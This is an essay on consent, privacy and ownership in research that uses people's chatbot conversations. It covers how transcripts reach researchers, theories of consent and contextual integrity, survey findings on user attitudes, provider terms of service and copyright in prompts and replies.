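# Consent and Ownership in Research on Human-AI Conversations

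## What a chatbot transcript contains and who has a claim on it

A chatbot transcript is the stored record of a conversation between a person and an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It contains what the person typed, pasted or uploaded, what the system replied, and the data the service logged about the exchange. Academics and AI companies study these records to find out what people use chatbots for and where the systems fail them. Few of these people were taking part in a study when they typed. They wanted things like a cover letter or a second opinion on a rash, and the provider, the company that runs the service, stored the conversations.

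Several people can have a claim on the same chatbot conversation, and "permission" can refer to several things that different people give. This makes it hard to determine whether researchers may later use the text and who gets to decide.

### The record

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives a fair picture of what a provider holds. User content includes prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and material from any outside service the user has connected. OpenAI also keeps account details such as name, date of birth and payment information, and records the IP address, the time of each request, the type of device and its general location. If a user connects their phone's address book, the company also uploads contact information about people who may never have used ChatGPT.

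Users can ask for a copy of much of this data. OpenAI's archive contains their chat history and other account data (*Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*), including a list of the conversations they have shared by link (*Data Export*). Researchers usually need far less. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates and kept five fields for each entry: user ID, session title, session identifier, time and text.

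A chatbot service normally generates a conversation's title from its contents, so the title alone can reveal that somebody asked about a divorce or a lump. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, audited 42 chatbot websites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent prompts word for word.

A chatbot transcript most closely resembles a search log. Bekos and colleagues point out that chatbot users describe their symptoms and circumstances over long exchanges, whereas search queries tend to be short. A transcript therefore often contains the reason for a question as well as the question. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Chats ranked above emails and social media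 posts in sensitivity and below text messages and phone calls. Even so, users' ratings of chats did not differ significantly from their ratings of browsing history.

People write social media posts for others to read, even if the posts reach the wrong readers, but someone typing to a chatbot usually has no human reader in mind. An interview can draw out equally personal material, but the interviewee knows that a researcher is listening. The researcher can also steer away from a story about somebody else's illness, which nobody does in an ordinary chat. People also paste in text such as contracts or friends' messages, so a good part of a transcript may have been written by someone who took no part in the conversation.

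Most of the legal terms used below come from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, defines such data as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A user's remark about their mother is therefore personal data about her. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data and is legally responsible for that processing. A provider is a controller for the chats on its consumer service, and a university that obtains copies and decides what to do with them becomes one too.

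Pseudonymised data have had their direct identifiers removed, but someone with additional information, such as a list matching code numbers to names, can still link them to a person. Data are anonymised if nobody could reasonably identify anyone from them, and the GDPR no longer applies to them.

Free text can rarely be made fully anonymous. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot built for guided reflection, reports that a scan of 17,930 turns of conversation found no direct identifiers. Participants had still named schools, employers, friends and relatives, so the research team paraphrased their conversations instead of quoting them. Writing style is also a clue to who wrote a text, and it remains after names are deleted. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from conversations with a companion app, states that "removing identifiers does not remove authorship."

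### From the user's screen to the researcher

In some studies, participants talk to a chatbot and the conversation is itself the research data. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg deal with such studies in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*. This is primary use, because researchers use the transcript for the purpose they collected it for. Secondary research uses data that somebody first created or collected for another purpose, and it includes any study of ordinary ChatGPT histories. A transcript can also move from primary to secondary use. Alzughbi and colleagues warn that transcripts from a study can end up in model training or in analyses across studies that participants could not easily have foreseen.

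Ordinary chats reach researchers by five routes:

- The provider analyses the conversations on its own servers.
- Somebody offers a free chatbot service and records what visitors type.
- Users donate an exported copy of their own history.
- Researchers scrape share links, the web addresses that users create to show a chat to others.
- Researchers buy chats from a data broker or a similar company.

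The last two need some caution. A working share link is poor evidence that the user meant to publish anything. Tran and colleagues recall that in August 2025 Google turned out to be indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by mistake, some containing passport numbers and medical records. Conversations can also be exposed without any mistake by the user. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined nine chatbot services and found that some providers put no access control on conversation links, which let advertising trackers read the whole exchange.

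Bought chats vary even more in their origins. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories obtained through Measure Protocol, a data company whose contributors had opted in and been paid. By contrast, the security firm Koi found that the Urban VPN browser extension copied entire AI conversations, whether or not the user had switched on its "protection" feature, and passed them on for sale. The Decoder, in *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats*, counted eight such extensions with more than eight million users between them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*, the affiliated data broker was BiScience, and the stated purpose of the sales was marketing analytics.

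Those buyers were advertisers, and no one has reported that the chats were used in a research project. Still, a researcher who buys a file of conversations may be unable to tell from the file how the seller got them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) uses records described as "licensed, consent-based", and its author did not recheck how each one was collected.

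### The claimants

The user has the clearest claim to a transcript because they wrote the prompts. Tran and colleagues found that 47% of the people they surveyed had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% had asked about their finances, and roughly a quarter had used it for mental health support. Someone who recognises the user can do them serious harm with such material. Users may also want to share it with researchers, and some accept a few dollars for it.

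Stored chats are part of a provider's business. For example, Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI-generated characters, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and in December selected a buyer that had bid more than $32 million for the platform. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it is not selling user data to a data buyer. It says that chat histories will transfer with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the accounts of under-18s are excluded from the sale.

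Bradbury (2026) reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that 42 attorneys general objected to an earlier version of the sale, which covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a privacy ombudsman, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The office also pointed to a reply in which a Character.AI chatbot had assured a user that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. Because chat archives can be put up for sale, the company able to open one to researchers may not be the company that the user typed to.

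People mentioned are living people whom a transcript describes, quotes or names but who took no part in the conversation. They run much the same risk of exposure as the user, but they have no account or settings to change and usually don't know the text exists. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) tested ways of searching a personal archive from LINE, a messaging app, by giving an export of it to Google's NotebookLM. The other people in those messages had not agreed to this, and no ethics committee had reviewed it. The paper acknowledges these as "substantial ethical limitations".

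An employer or school may hold the account. OpenAI (2026) promises its business and education customers that "you own your inputs and outputs", where the law allows, and "you" here means the organisation. The owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can use an OpenAI compliance tool to retrieve time-stamped conversations and uploaded files. Members of Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot export their own chats, and in ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, export is off until the workspace owner enables it, as OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* explains. The organisation also has reason to be cautious, since staff may have pasted in client files or unpublished work.

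Researchers want access to transcripts, and the public's interest in knowing how chatbots affect people supports their claim. Surveys are a weak substitute for transcripts. Tran and colleagues noted that their respondents reported much less creative writing, sexual roleplay and programming than studies of chat logs had found. Differences between the samples may explain some of that gap, but they do little to dispel the suspicion that people under-report sexual roleplay.

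However, a good cause does not seem to earn researchers much trust. In the same survey, each respondent judged 30 hypothetical uses of their own chats, and uses by university researchers were rated no more appropriate than uses by insurance companies. In the baseline case, which had every safeguard the survey offered, a hospital received anonymised chats from users whose consent it had sought in advance. The estimated appropriateness rating was still only about 41 out of 100. People may be more generous to a real project that they can question than to a hypothetical one. Even so, researchers should not assume that users see them as naturally entitled to the data.

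### Four permissions

A researcher who claims to have permission to use a transcript may mean any of four things.

Research consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study. Research ethics generally requires it, and it must come from that person or someone entitled to act for them.

The GDPR lists six legal bases, or grounds on which a controller may process personal data, and consent is one of them. A company can process the same chat on different bases for different purposes. OpenAI, for example, relies on its contract with a European user to process a prompt and produce an answer, but on consent to personalise advertisements using past chats. A company can therefore store a conversation lawfully even if nobody in it agreed to be in a study.

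A licence is permission to copy, analyse or publish the text. It comes from whoever owns the copyright, or from the contract under which the researcher received the material.

Ethics approval is an ethics committee's decision that a study may go ahead. In the United States, the committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB. It weighs the risks and the arrangements for consent, but it does not own the text and cannot agree to take part on anyone's behalf. In some cases it can excuse researchers from asking for consent, but that does not mean the participants have consented.

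These permissions come from different parties and cover different things, so having one is little indication that a project has the others. The ten app users whose conversations make up *RealCompanion* consented to research use and to release. The project relied on their explicit consent under the GDPR for special category data, which includes health information and is more strictly protected. An internal committee of the company that handled the data approved the project, and no IRB took part. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* used licensed records but claimed neither ethics approval nor an exemption from it. Permission to analyze a text does not settle whether one may print it, and the right to publish had still to be confirmed.

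*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of an AI agent that took part in group chats, is unusually careful about consent. Twelve group members agreed to be interviewed, and the researchers separately sought agreement to use the chats. They held that "presence consent is insufficient for processing consent", meaning that people who stay in a group with an AI agent have not agreed to have their messages analysed. The study had no university affiliation and so did not require IRB review. The researchers followed the guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers instead.

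### The two sisters

Suppose a woman receives several messages from her adult sister about the sister's depression. She pastes the messages into a chatbot and asks it how to reply. Her sister does not know that she has done this. Two years later, a university wants the chat for a research project.

Can the woman consent to sharing the chat when it includes her sister's messages? Do the terms she accepted when she opened the account matter, and could the provider hand over the chat without asking her? If the university removes both names, can the person whose depression is described still be identified? Does an ethics committee have to review the project first? And if somebody ought to ask the sister, how could they do so without telling her where her messages went?

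## What a user's consent can authorise

The woman had to accept the chatbot's terms to open her account. Whether her acceptance also permits research on her chats depends on what makes consent valid.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's valid consent lifts that duty for one operation. Invalid consent leaves the duty in place even if the patient signed a form. In one of Dougherty's cases, a man who does not want to become sterile signs a consent form for the removal of his prostate because his physician has not told him it will make him sterile. The physician cannot appeal to the signature, since it resulted from the physician's failure to inform him.

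Bioethicists usually require that people are told the relevant facts, understand them, choose voluntarily and have the capacity to choose. Capacity matters most for children and people in distress. *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds two further conditions. People consent to an act under a particular description, so permission for one thing does not cover another. They may also change their minds, so a patient's refusal counts even if she agreed several times before.

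### Clicking "accept"

Even if a provider publishes everything users need to know, few may read it. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 chatbot users in the United Kingdom for *Hoovered up as a data point*, and only 23.7% said they had read the privacy policy or terms of use.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent, so that figure does not settle the matter. Some say people must understand the purpose, risks and alternatives. Others say the person asking need only make a reasonable effort to explain them. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other side had to disclose. Dougherty quotes a later paper in which they require people to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to.

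For research, a click on "accept" probably fails to meet even this low standard. Most people who click believe they are opening an account. Many also misunderstand what happens to their chats afterwards. In the British survey, 36% wrongly thought that opting out of model training would also remove what the model had already learned from them. Only 39.8% had heard that a company's staff might read users' chats.

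Clicking to accept the terms comes closer to meeting the requirement that consent be voluntary. By a common test, people are coerced if refusing would leave them worse off than they are entitled to be, and a person who declines the terms usually only goes without the chatbot. A student whose course requires the chatbot has less choice. A single button also doesn't let users accept the service while refusing to take part in a study.

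Specific consent is harder to obtain, because terms written before a study exists can describe it only in general words. Researchers can address this with broad or dynamic consent. Broad consent covers a defined area of future research and, according to *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, relies on a trustworthy system of oversight. Dynamic consent requires researchers to ask people again for each new project. European law sets its own conditions for both, and opening an account does not by default give either kind of consent.

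Users can delete a chat or close their account, but this does not delete copies that researchers already hold, and users cannot withdraw from a study they don't know about. Providers do offer some controls, but Malki and colleagues found that only 28.9% of users knew they could opt out of model training and only 7.1% had done so. The woman's click therefore strongly suggests that she wanted an answer from the chatbot, but it is poor evidence that she agreed to become a research participant.

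### Claims a user cannot waive

Suppose the university asks the woman properly. She reads a clear explanation of the project, thinks about it for a week and says yes. Her consent is now valid, but it still does not cover her sister.

A person who consents releases someone else from a duty by giving up a claim, and people can give up only their own claims. Dougherty calls the area over which someone has authority, including their person and property, their "personal domain". A woman can agree to a test of her own blood but not of her sister's. If the sister has a claim that others keep her depression private, that claim is the sister's, so the woman's consent removes only the woman's own ground for complaint.

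One objection is that the woman's own story includes her sister, and people do seem to have some authority to tell their own story even when it involves others. They talk about their relatives in research interviews and publish memoirs about them, and few would expect an interviewer to ask every relative for consent. But writing "my sister is depressed and I don't know how to help" describes the woman's own problem, while pasting in what her sister wrote hands over text that the sister meant for one reader. A single prompt may well contain both kinds of material.

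The argument does not rule out studying the chat. The sister's claim could be slight, could lapse once nobody can identify her, or could be outweighed by a strong public interest. But the researcher needs some such reason for including her, because the woman's consent does not provide one. Sometimes one person may decide for another, as when a patient has lost the capacity to choose, but depression does not normally remove an adult's capacity, and being her sister does not make the woman her proxy.

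The same applies to everyone else with a stake in the record. An employee who pastes in a client's letter cannot waive the client's claim to confidentiality, and a provider that opens its archive gives up only its own objections. Researchers cannot always solve the problem by deleting the part that belongs to someone who has not agreed. If they cut the sister's messages, the woman's questions about how to answer them may still reveal most of what the sister wrote.

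### Contextual integrity

Consent theory is about who agreed, while Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is about whether information moved in a way that fits the setting in which people shared it. Tran and colleagues summarise the theory as describing any flow of information by five parameters: the type of data, the data subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information is passed on). The sister's messages have gone through two such flows, and the university proposes a third.

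| Parameter | Sister texts the woman | Woman pastes the texts into a chatbot | Chat enters a research archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Symptoms and feelings | The same, plus the woman's worries | The same, plus the chatbot's replies |
| Data subject | The sister | Both sisters | Both sisters |
| Sender | The sister | The woman | The woman or the provider |
| Recipient | The woman | The provider | Researchers and anyone they admit |
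| Transmission principle | Family confidence | In return for an answer, under the provider's terms | Whatever consent, anonymisation and access rules the project sets |

The sensitive content hardly changes from left to right, but the recipients and conditions change completely. Saying that the woman had already given the messages to a company is therefore a weak defence of the archive, because she gave them for one purpose and her sister had given them to her for another.

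Under contextual integrity, a new flow of information can still be acceptable if it respects the norms of the original setting. Consent is only one possible transmission principle. Researchers might instead promise confidentiality, or restrict who can open the file and forbid them to pass it on. But chatbots have few settled norms. Doctors have promised confidentiality since antiquity, while people have had only a few years to decide whether a chatbot is more like a search engine, a diary or an adviser. Contextual integrity is useful for identifying what the university's plan changes, but so far it is less useful for judging whether users would accept it.

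### The case for research without individual consent

Consent is one of several possible justifications for using someone's data. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* lists three others from health research regulation: anonymisation, benefit to the person concerned, and the public interest. Much of the debate about them concerns hospital records. Like chats, most of these records were created to help somebody, and researchers became interested in them only later.

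Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, start from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by ought to rescue if the only risk is muddy clothes. From this they derive a collective duty of easy rescue, which holds that when many people can each contribute with little sacrifice and others stand to gain a great deal, each of them ought to contribute. They count letting researchers use one's medical record as such a contribution.

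They also argue that asking for consent distorts the results. A review of 17 studies found that people who agreed to research on their records differed from those who refused in age, sex, race, education, income and health, and that the differences followed no pattern statisticians could correct for. When the Hamburg Cancer Registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70%. A study of harm from chatbots could be distorted in the same way. If people whose conversations went badly are the least willing to share them, a study based on volunteers will miss many cases of harm.

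Hospitals store the records whether or not anyone studies them, so refusing consent does not protect them from theft. Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that breaches at American healthcare providers expose about 0.02% of people's records each year, and that research accounts for only some of these breaches. They compare this with a 0.7% yearly chance of injury on the road. Where the risk is more than minimal, they think researchers should normally seek consent.

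Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, denies that the duty Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe is a duty of rescue. Rescue prevents harm, whereas their duty is to provide large benefits at little sacrifice. Ploug argues that such a duty would oblige a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is bathing safely in a pond. Ploug adds that medical research prevents harm only sometimes, and after long delays, and that people can help more directly, for instance by giving blood.

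Ploug also doubts the argument from bias, because volunteers may differ from refusers without making a particular result wrong, and researchers can sometimes adjust for the differences. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that nobody can fully check such an adjustment, because the outcomes of the people who refused remain unknown. They seem right about that. But Ploug also argues that a biased sample cannot create a duty to take part, and is a reason to make participation compulsory only if people already have that duty.

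*When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a systematic review, points out that researchers may still be able to request consent even where doing so would bias the sample. A chatbot provider can usually message its account holders, but a university with a file of anonymous chats usually has no way to contact the people who wrote them.

De-identification lowers the risk but does not prevent every harm. Ploug cites a study that found people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 a year more than average. Such a finding can feed prejudice against fat people without identifying any participant, and research on people who confide in companion apps could have a similar effect. Between 12% and 15% of patients already withhold information from health staff because they worry about privacy. If chatbot users did the same after hearing about research archives,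 they would get worse answers and researchers would get less truthful data.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what consent is for. If consent exists to protect people from harm, it is less necessary when the risk is lower. But if it exists to let people govern what happens in their own lives, a harmless study can still wrong someone who would have refused. Ploug adds that an ethics committee cannot weigh the considerations on a person's behalf, because it does not know what that person values.

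Even on the protective view, the argument fits chats less well than hospital records. Porsdam Mann and colleagues single out mental health as an area where a breach is more likely to do harm, and a long personal conversation identifies its author more easily than a diagnostic code does. Their case is most convincing for research that produces only totals and lets no outsider read the conversations.

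Supporters of data solidarity would move much of the decision about data use from individuals to society. *Patients’ knowledge, preferences, and perspectives about data protection and data control* describes the version by Prainsack and colleagues, in which society should support uses of data that bring considerable public benefit without grave risk and prohibit uses that carry grave risk for little benefit. *Solidarity or Segregation?* applies the idea to ChatGPT Health and argues that individual control cannot correct the imbalance of power between companies and users. It recommends remedies for people harmed by data use and a rule requiring companies to return part of their profits to the public.

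*A solidarity paradox* argues that this approach runs into difficulty when future uses are undefined, because people cannot easily tell who will benefit or whom they are showing solidarity with. A chatbot user who gives up a veto for the common good could find that the provider benefits most.

According to *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, national schemes for reusing patient data in England and Australia failed because they lacked public support. In the discussion groups in *Let's get the best quality research we can*, every participant would have let researchers review their records if asked, but they split evenly over whether researchers had to ask, which one participant called "just etiquette". This suggests that people can mind not being asked even when they would have said yes.

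### How ChatGPT users judge the sharing of their chats

Tran and colleagues measured how much such considerations weigh with users. Their 300 respondents all used ChatGPT at least monthly, and the 30 uses that each of them judged were vignettes, or short invented cases, in which seven factors varied at random:

- who received the chats
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
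- whether anyone had asked or informed the user
- whether the chats were anonymised
- whether software had removed identifying details

Respondents rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings on each question. The team then fitted a linear mixed model, which estimates the effect of each factor while accounting for some people's tendency to give higher ratings throughout.

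Only the last three factors had a detectable effect on how appropriate a use seemed. The model's predictions for a US hospital that uses all of someone's conversations to improve people's experience with AI show how large the effects were.

| Safeguards | Change | Predicted appropriateness (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent sought, chats anonymised, identifying details removed | – | 41.38 |
| Nobody informs the user | −4.15 | 37.23 |
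| The chats are also not anonymised | −1.36 | 35.87 |
| Identifying details also stay in | −2.03 | 33.84 |

Together, the three safeguards raise the score by about seven and a half points, but even with all three it stays below the midpoint of 50. Concern rises from 62.36 to 68.23 as the safeguards are removed, although the effect of anonymisation on concern narrowly misses statistical significance.

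The apparent effect of consent may mostly be an effect of notice. Uses where the user was only informed scored 0.37 points below uses where the user was asked for consent, a gap well within the margin of error. The vignettes also described users as "asked for consent" without mentioning whether they agreed. The survey therefore shows that people dislike secret sharing, but it provides little evidence about how they judge a project they have agreed to join.

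University social scientists scored 0.31 points above a hospital, and university computer scientists scored 1.04 points above it. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The recipient's purpose made no detectable difference either, whether it was to study the risks of AI or to personalise advertising. Even taking the estimates at face value, a university computer scientist who builds a public dataset with every safeguard in place scores only 42.55. The survey could easily have missed a difference of one or two points between recipients, but it probably would have detected a difference of ten points.

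The paper's table of results contains some errors. A t value is an estimate divided by its standard error, so the comparison between informing and asking should have a t value of about −0.52, but the paper prints −5.42. For chats that are not anonymised, the printed t value of −2.36 implies a p value of about 0.02, but the paper reports one below 0.001. The appropriateness figures for recipients in China and the European Union are identical to those for a big tech company and a university computer scientist, so they can't be used to judge the effect of location. These errors don't change the main findings on notice and identifying details.

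The missing effect of purpose is harder to interpret. In another part of the survey, respondents rated their willingness to let chatbots use their chat history at 62.9 out of 100 for more personalised replies, but at 26.6 for making their social media posts more popular. These questions measured willingness instead of appropriateness, and the team added them after registering its plan, but the answers suggest that purpose matters to people when a question draws their attention to it.

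Respondents may also have skimmed the vignettes. Someone reading 30 near-identical paragraphs quickly could easily miss a change from a hospital to an insurance company. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because it noticeably lengthened the survey and annoyed participants.

A more general weakness of hypothetical cases is that respondents gain or lose nothing by their answers. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), whose *PrivacySim* reuses some of this survey's data, note that people routinely act against their stated attitudes when they make real privacy decisions. The survey's sample also had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the United States as a whole.

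Respondents also disagreed a good deal. The mean rating across all vignettes was 37.6, with a standard deviation of 31.3, so a fair number of ratings must have been above the midpoint. Respondents who worried more about companies collecting personal data gave lower ratings, and a 28-point difference in worry was associated with about as large a drop as removing all three safeguards. Some users would probably welcome a research project that others would find intrusive, and a researcher cannot tell which users would welcome it without asking them.

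## Terms of service and ownership of a transcript

OpenAI and Anthropic tell their users that the users own their chats. A researcher who cannot ask users for permission might ask the provider instead, assuming that the company owns the chats on its servers. Whether the user or the company owns a chat depends on how ownership is defined.

Owning a chat could mean any of four things, and each can belong to a different person. It could mean holding the copyright, which is the right to stop other people from copying a text. It could mean having rights under the contract in which the user and provider settle what each may do with the chat. Some people mean property in the information itself, so that a person would own the fact of her depression much as she owns her bicycle. It could also mean control of the file, since whoever stores it can in practice open it, copy it and hand it over, whatever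 anyone else's rights are.

### What users and providers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for consumers outside Europe, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) divide the rights in much the same way.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploads | The user keeps whatever rights they have | The same |
| Replies | OpenAI assigns its rights, "if any", to the user | The same, if the user has complied with the terms |
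| Company's permitted uses | Running, developing and improving its services, obeying the law, enforcing its policies, safety | Running and improving its services, developing other products |
| Model training | Allowed unless the user opts out | Allowed unless the user opts out, and even then for chats that the user rates or that Anthropic's systems flag for safety review |
| Limits on the user | No automated extraction of data or replies, no use of replies to build competing models | No scraping, no building of competing products or models |

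Neither company claims to own the chat. Each takes a broad permission to use it, and the opt-out covers only model training.

OpenAI lists research among its uses of data in its *US privacy policy* (2026), but not in its contract. The company describes the policy as an important document that is not part of the contract. Its example of research is the development of new features, which is quite different from a university's study of loneliness. OpenAI also reserves the right to share de-identified data with third parties for the purposes in the policy. "De-identified" is an American term, and such data may still count as personal data in Europe. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, an analysis by a site that tracks such documents, the version that took effect on 10 September 2026 lists research among the uses. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* also provides for research on de-identified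 data. Anthropic's clause on the use of chats mentions research once, where it allows the company to use flagged chats to "advance our safety research".

Europeans get a somewhat better contract from OpenAI. Its *Europe Terms of Use* apply the law of the user's own country instead of Californian law, and changes to the terms are not retroactive. A researcher with a chat from 2024 would therefore need to know the 2024 terms.

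Google's general terms of service, in their May 2024 version, also disclaim ownership of what its services generate. They differ in including a formal copyright licence, which is worldwide, non-exclusive and royalty-free, and which Google may extend to other users and its contractors. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have humans read them. Each also promised in some form not to sell user data. Christakis considers these promises genuine, but they still allow providers to share chats with contractors, whom users can rarely identify.

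The providers differ more over how long they keep a chat. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless it has legal or safety reasons to keep them, or has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account of a user who allowed training. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days if not, although users who agree can delete them earlier. Google can keep a Gemini chat for three years after the user deletes it if a human has reviewed it.

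### Why the ownership clause binds nobody else

Both companies open their ownership clause with "as between you and" the company. A contract binds only the people who made it, so this clause settles whether the company or the user has the better claim, but doesn't affect anyone else's claim.

OpenAI assigns the user its rights in ChatGPT's replies, "if any," so it may be assigning nothing. If a reply closely follows a newspaper article, OpenAI cannot assign the newspaper's rights because it never had them. OpenAI also warns that other people may receive similar replies, which the assignment does not cover. If two students ask for a haiku about autumn and get the same three lines, each owns the haiku as far as OpenAI is concerned, but neither can use the assignment to stop the other from publishing it.

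If a researcher has made no agreement with OpenAI, the user cannot enforce the ownership clause in OpenAI's terms against the researcher, and the researcher gets no licence from it. A researcher who has a ChatGPT account, however, has promised not to extract data automatically, and scraping share links could break that promise. Downloading one's own history with the export tool does not break it, because OpenAI provides the tool for that purpose.

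In both contracts, users also promise ("represent and warrant") that they have every permission needed to submit what they submit. The woman who pasted in her sister's messages made this promise, probably without knowing it, and it may well have been false. If so, OpenAI has grounds to complain about her, but it still does not have the sister's permission. Anthropic also requires users to cover its costs if they violate somebody else's rights, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

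### Copyright in prompts and replies

In the United States, copyright arises automatically when a person writes down something original. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that the work needs only a minimal degree of creativity. Names, titles and short phrases do not qualify, so a prompt like "Quick pasta recipe no garlic" has no copyright. A user who writes a page about a quarrel with their sister almost certainly owns the copyright in it.

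Copyright is harder to claim in the chatbot's replies because US law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had listed no human author, the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to become one.

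The Copyright Office had addressed that question in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, since the same prompt can produce many different outputs. However, people keep the copyright in their own writing where it remains recognisable in the output, and they can gain copyright in their creative changes to the output. An ordinary transcript can contain all of these cases. Probably nobody owns a poem that a user simply asked for, but if a user pastes in a cover letter and asks for a better version, much of the new letter may still be theirs.

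EU law has no special rule for machine-made text. The Court of Justice asks whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation and reflects free and creative choices, which suggests that copyright would not protect a poem written entirely by a chatbot. Even a fairly short prompt might be protected, since the court held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an eleven-word extract could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

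The two systems differ more in what they let researchers do without a licence. American researchers rely on fair use, which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. This test is flexible, but its outcome is hard to predict. A 2019 EU directive gives research organisations a firmer right to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, or analysis by computer. A contract cannot take this right away. The right covers only copying for analysis, so a university that wants to publish the conversations needs some other permission.

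Pasted text belongs to whoever wrote it, or sometimes to their employer. American courts have long applied this rule to letters. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), an appeals court stopped a biographer from publishing a book that drew heavily on J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters. The recipients had given the letters to university libraries, which owned the physical copies, but Salinger still owned the text. Similarly, a provider doesn't come to own the text of the sister's messages by storing them.

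Copyright would still do little for the sister, who would want to keep her depression private. It protects the wording of her messages but not the facts in them, so anyone may state in their own words that she is depressed.

### Should personal data be property?

European law gives people rights over their personal data but does not treat the data as property, so people cannot necessarily forbid the use of facts about themselves as they could forbid someone to take their belongings. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, and the GDPR gives people rights to see, correct, move and sometimes erase their data. They cannot sell these rights. Someone who consents to a company's use of their chats for five dollars can withdraw that consent a week later, unlike someone who sells a bicycle and then wants it back. The EU's 2019 directive on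 digital content covers services that people receive in exchange for personal data, but its preamble states that such data are not a commodity.

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued for a property right in personal data, mainly because companies would then have to negotiate before taking it. Such a right might also give users a share of the money that providers make from their chats. Unlike a contract, it would also bind companies that never made an agreement with the user. The people whose conversations the Urban VPN extension copied may have a claim against its maker under the extension's terms, but a property right would also give them a claim against every company that bought the chats.

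Pamela Samuelson, another legal scholar, replied in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000) that property rights are a poor fit for personal data because owners can normally sell their property and buyers can normally resell it. People who give data to one company for one purpose rarely want it resold. A market would also tempt those who need money most to permanently sell their most sensitive conversations.

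Ownership is also hard to assign because much of the information in chats concerns several people. A woman might tell a chatbot about her sister's depression, for example. If the sister owned that information, she could forbid the woman to talk about a large part of her own life. If both owned it, each would need the other's agreement to tell a doctor.

The argument about strangers is the best one for property rights, but it is weaker in Europe. A company that buys chats there becomes a data controller, so Europeans already have rights against it, and they keep those rights even if they were paid for the chats. The case for property rights is stronger in the United States, where no general federal law gives people such protection.

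### Accounts that belong to employers and schools

On business and school accounts, the terms give ownership to the organisation rather than the person typing. OpenAI's *Business terms* and Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which cover schools, both leave the rights in inputs and outputs to the customer, and Anthropic disclaims any rights of its own.

These clauses, too, bind only the provider and the organisation. American law treats an employer as the author of what staff write as part of their jobs, so a company often holds the copyright in its employees' prompts anyway. In Germany, employees remain the authors, though the employer usually gets the right to use the work. Pupils are not employees and normally own their essays, and their school's contract with Anthropic cannot change that.

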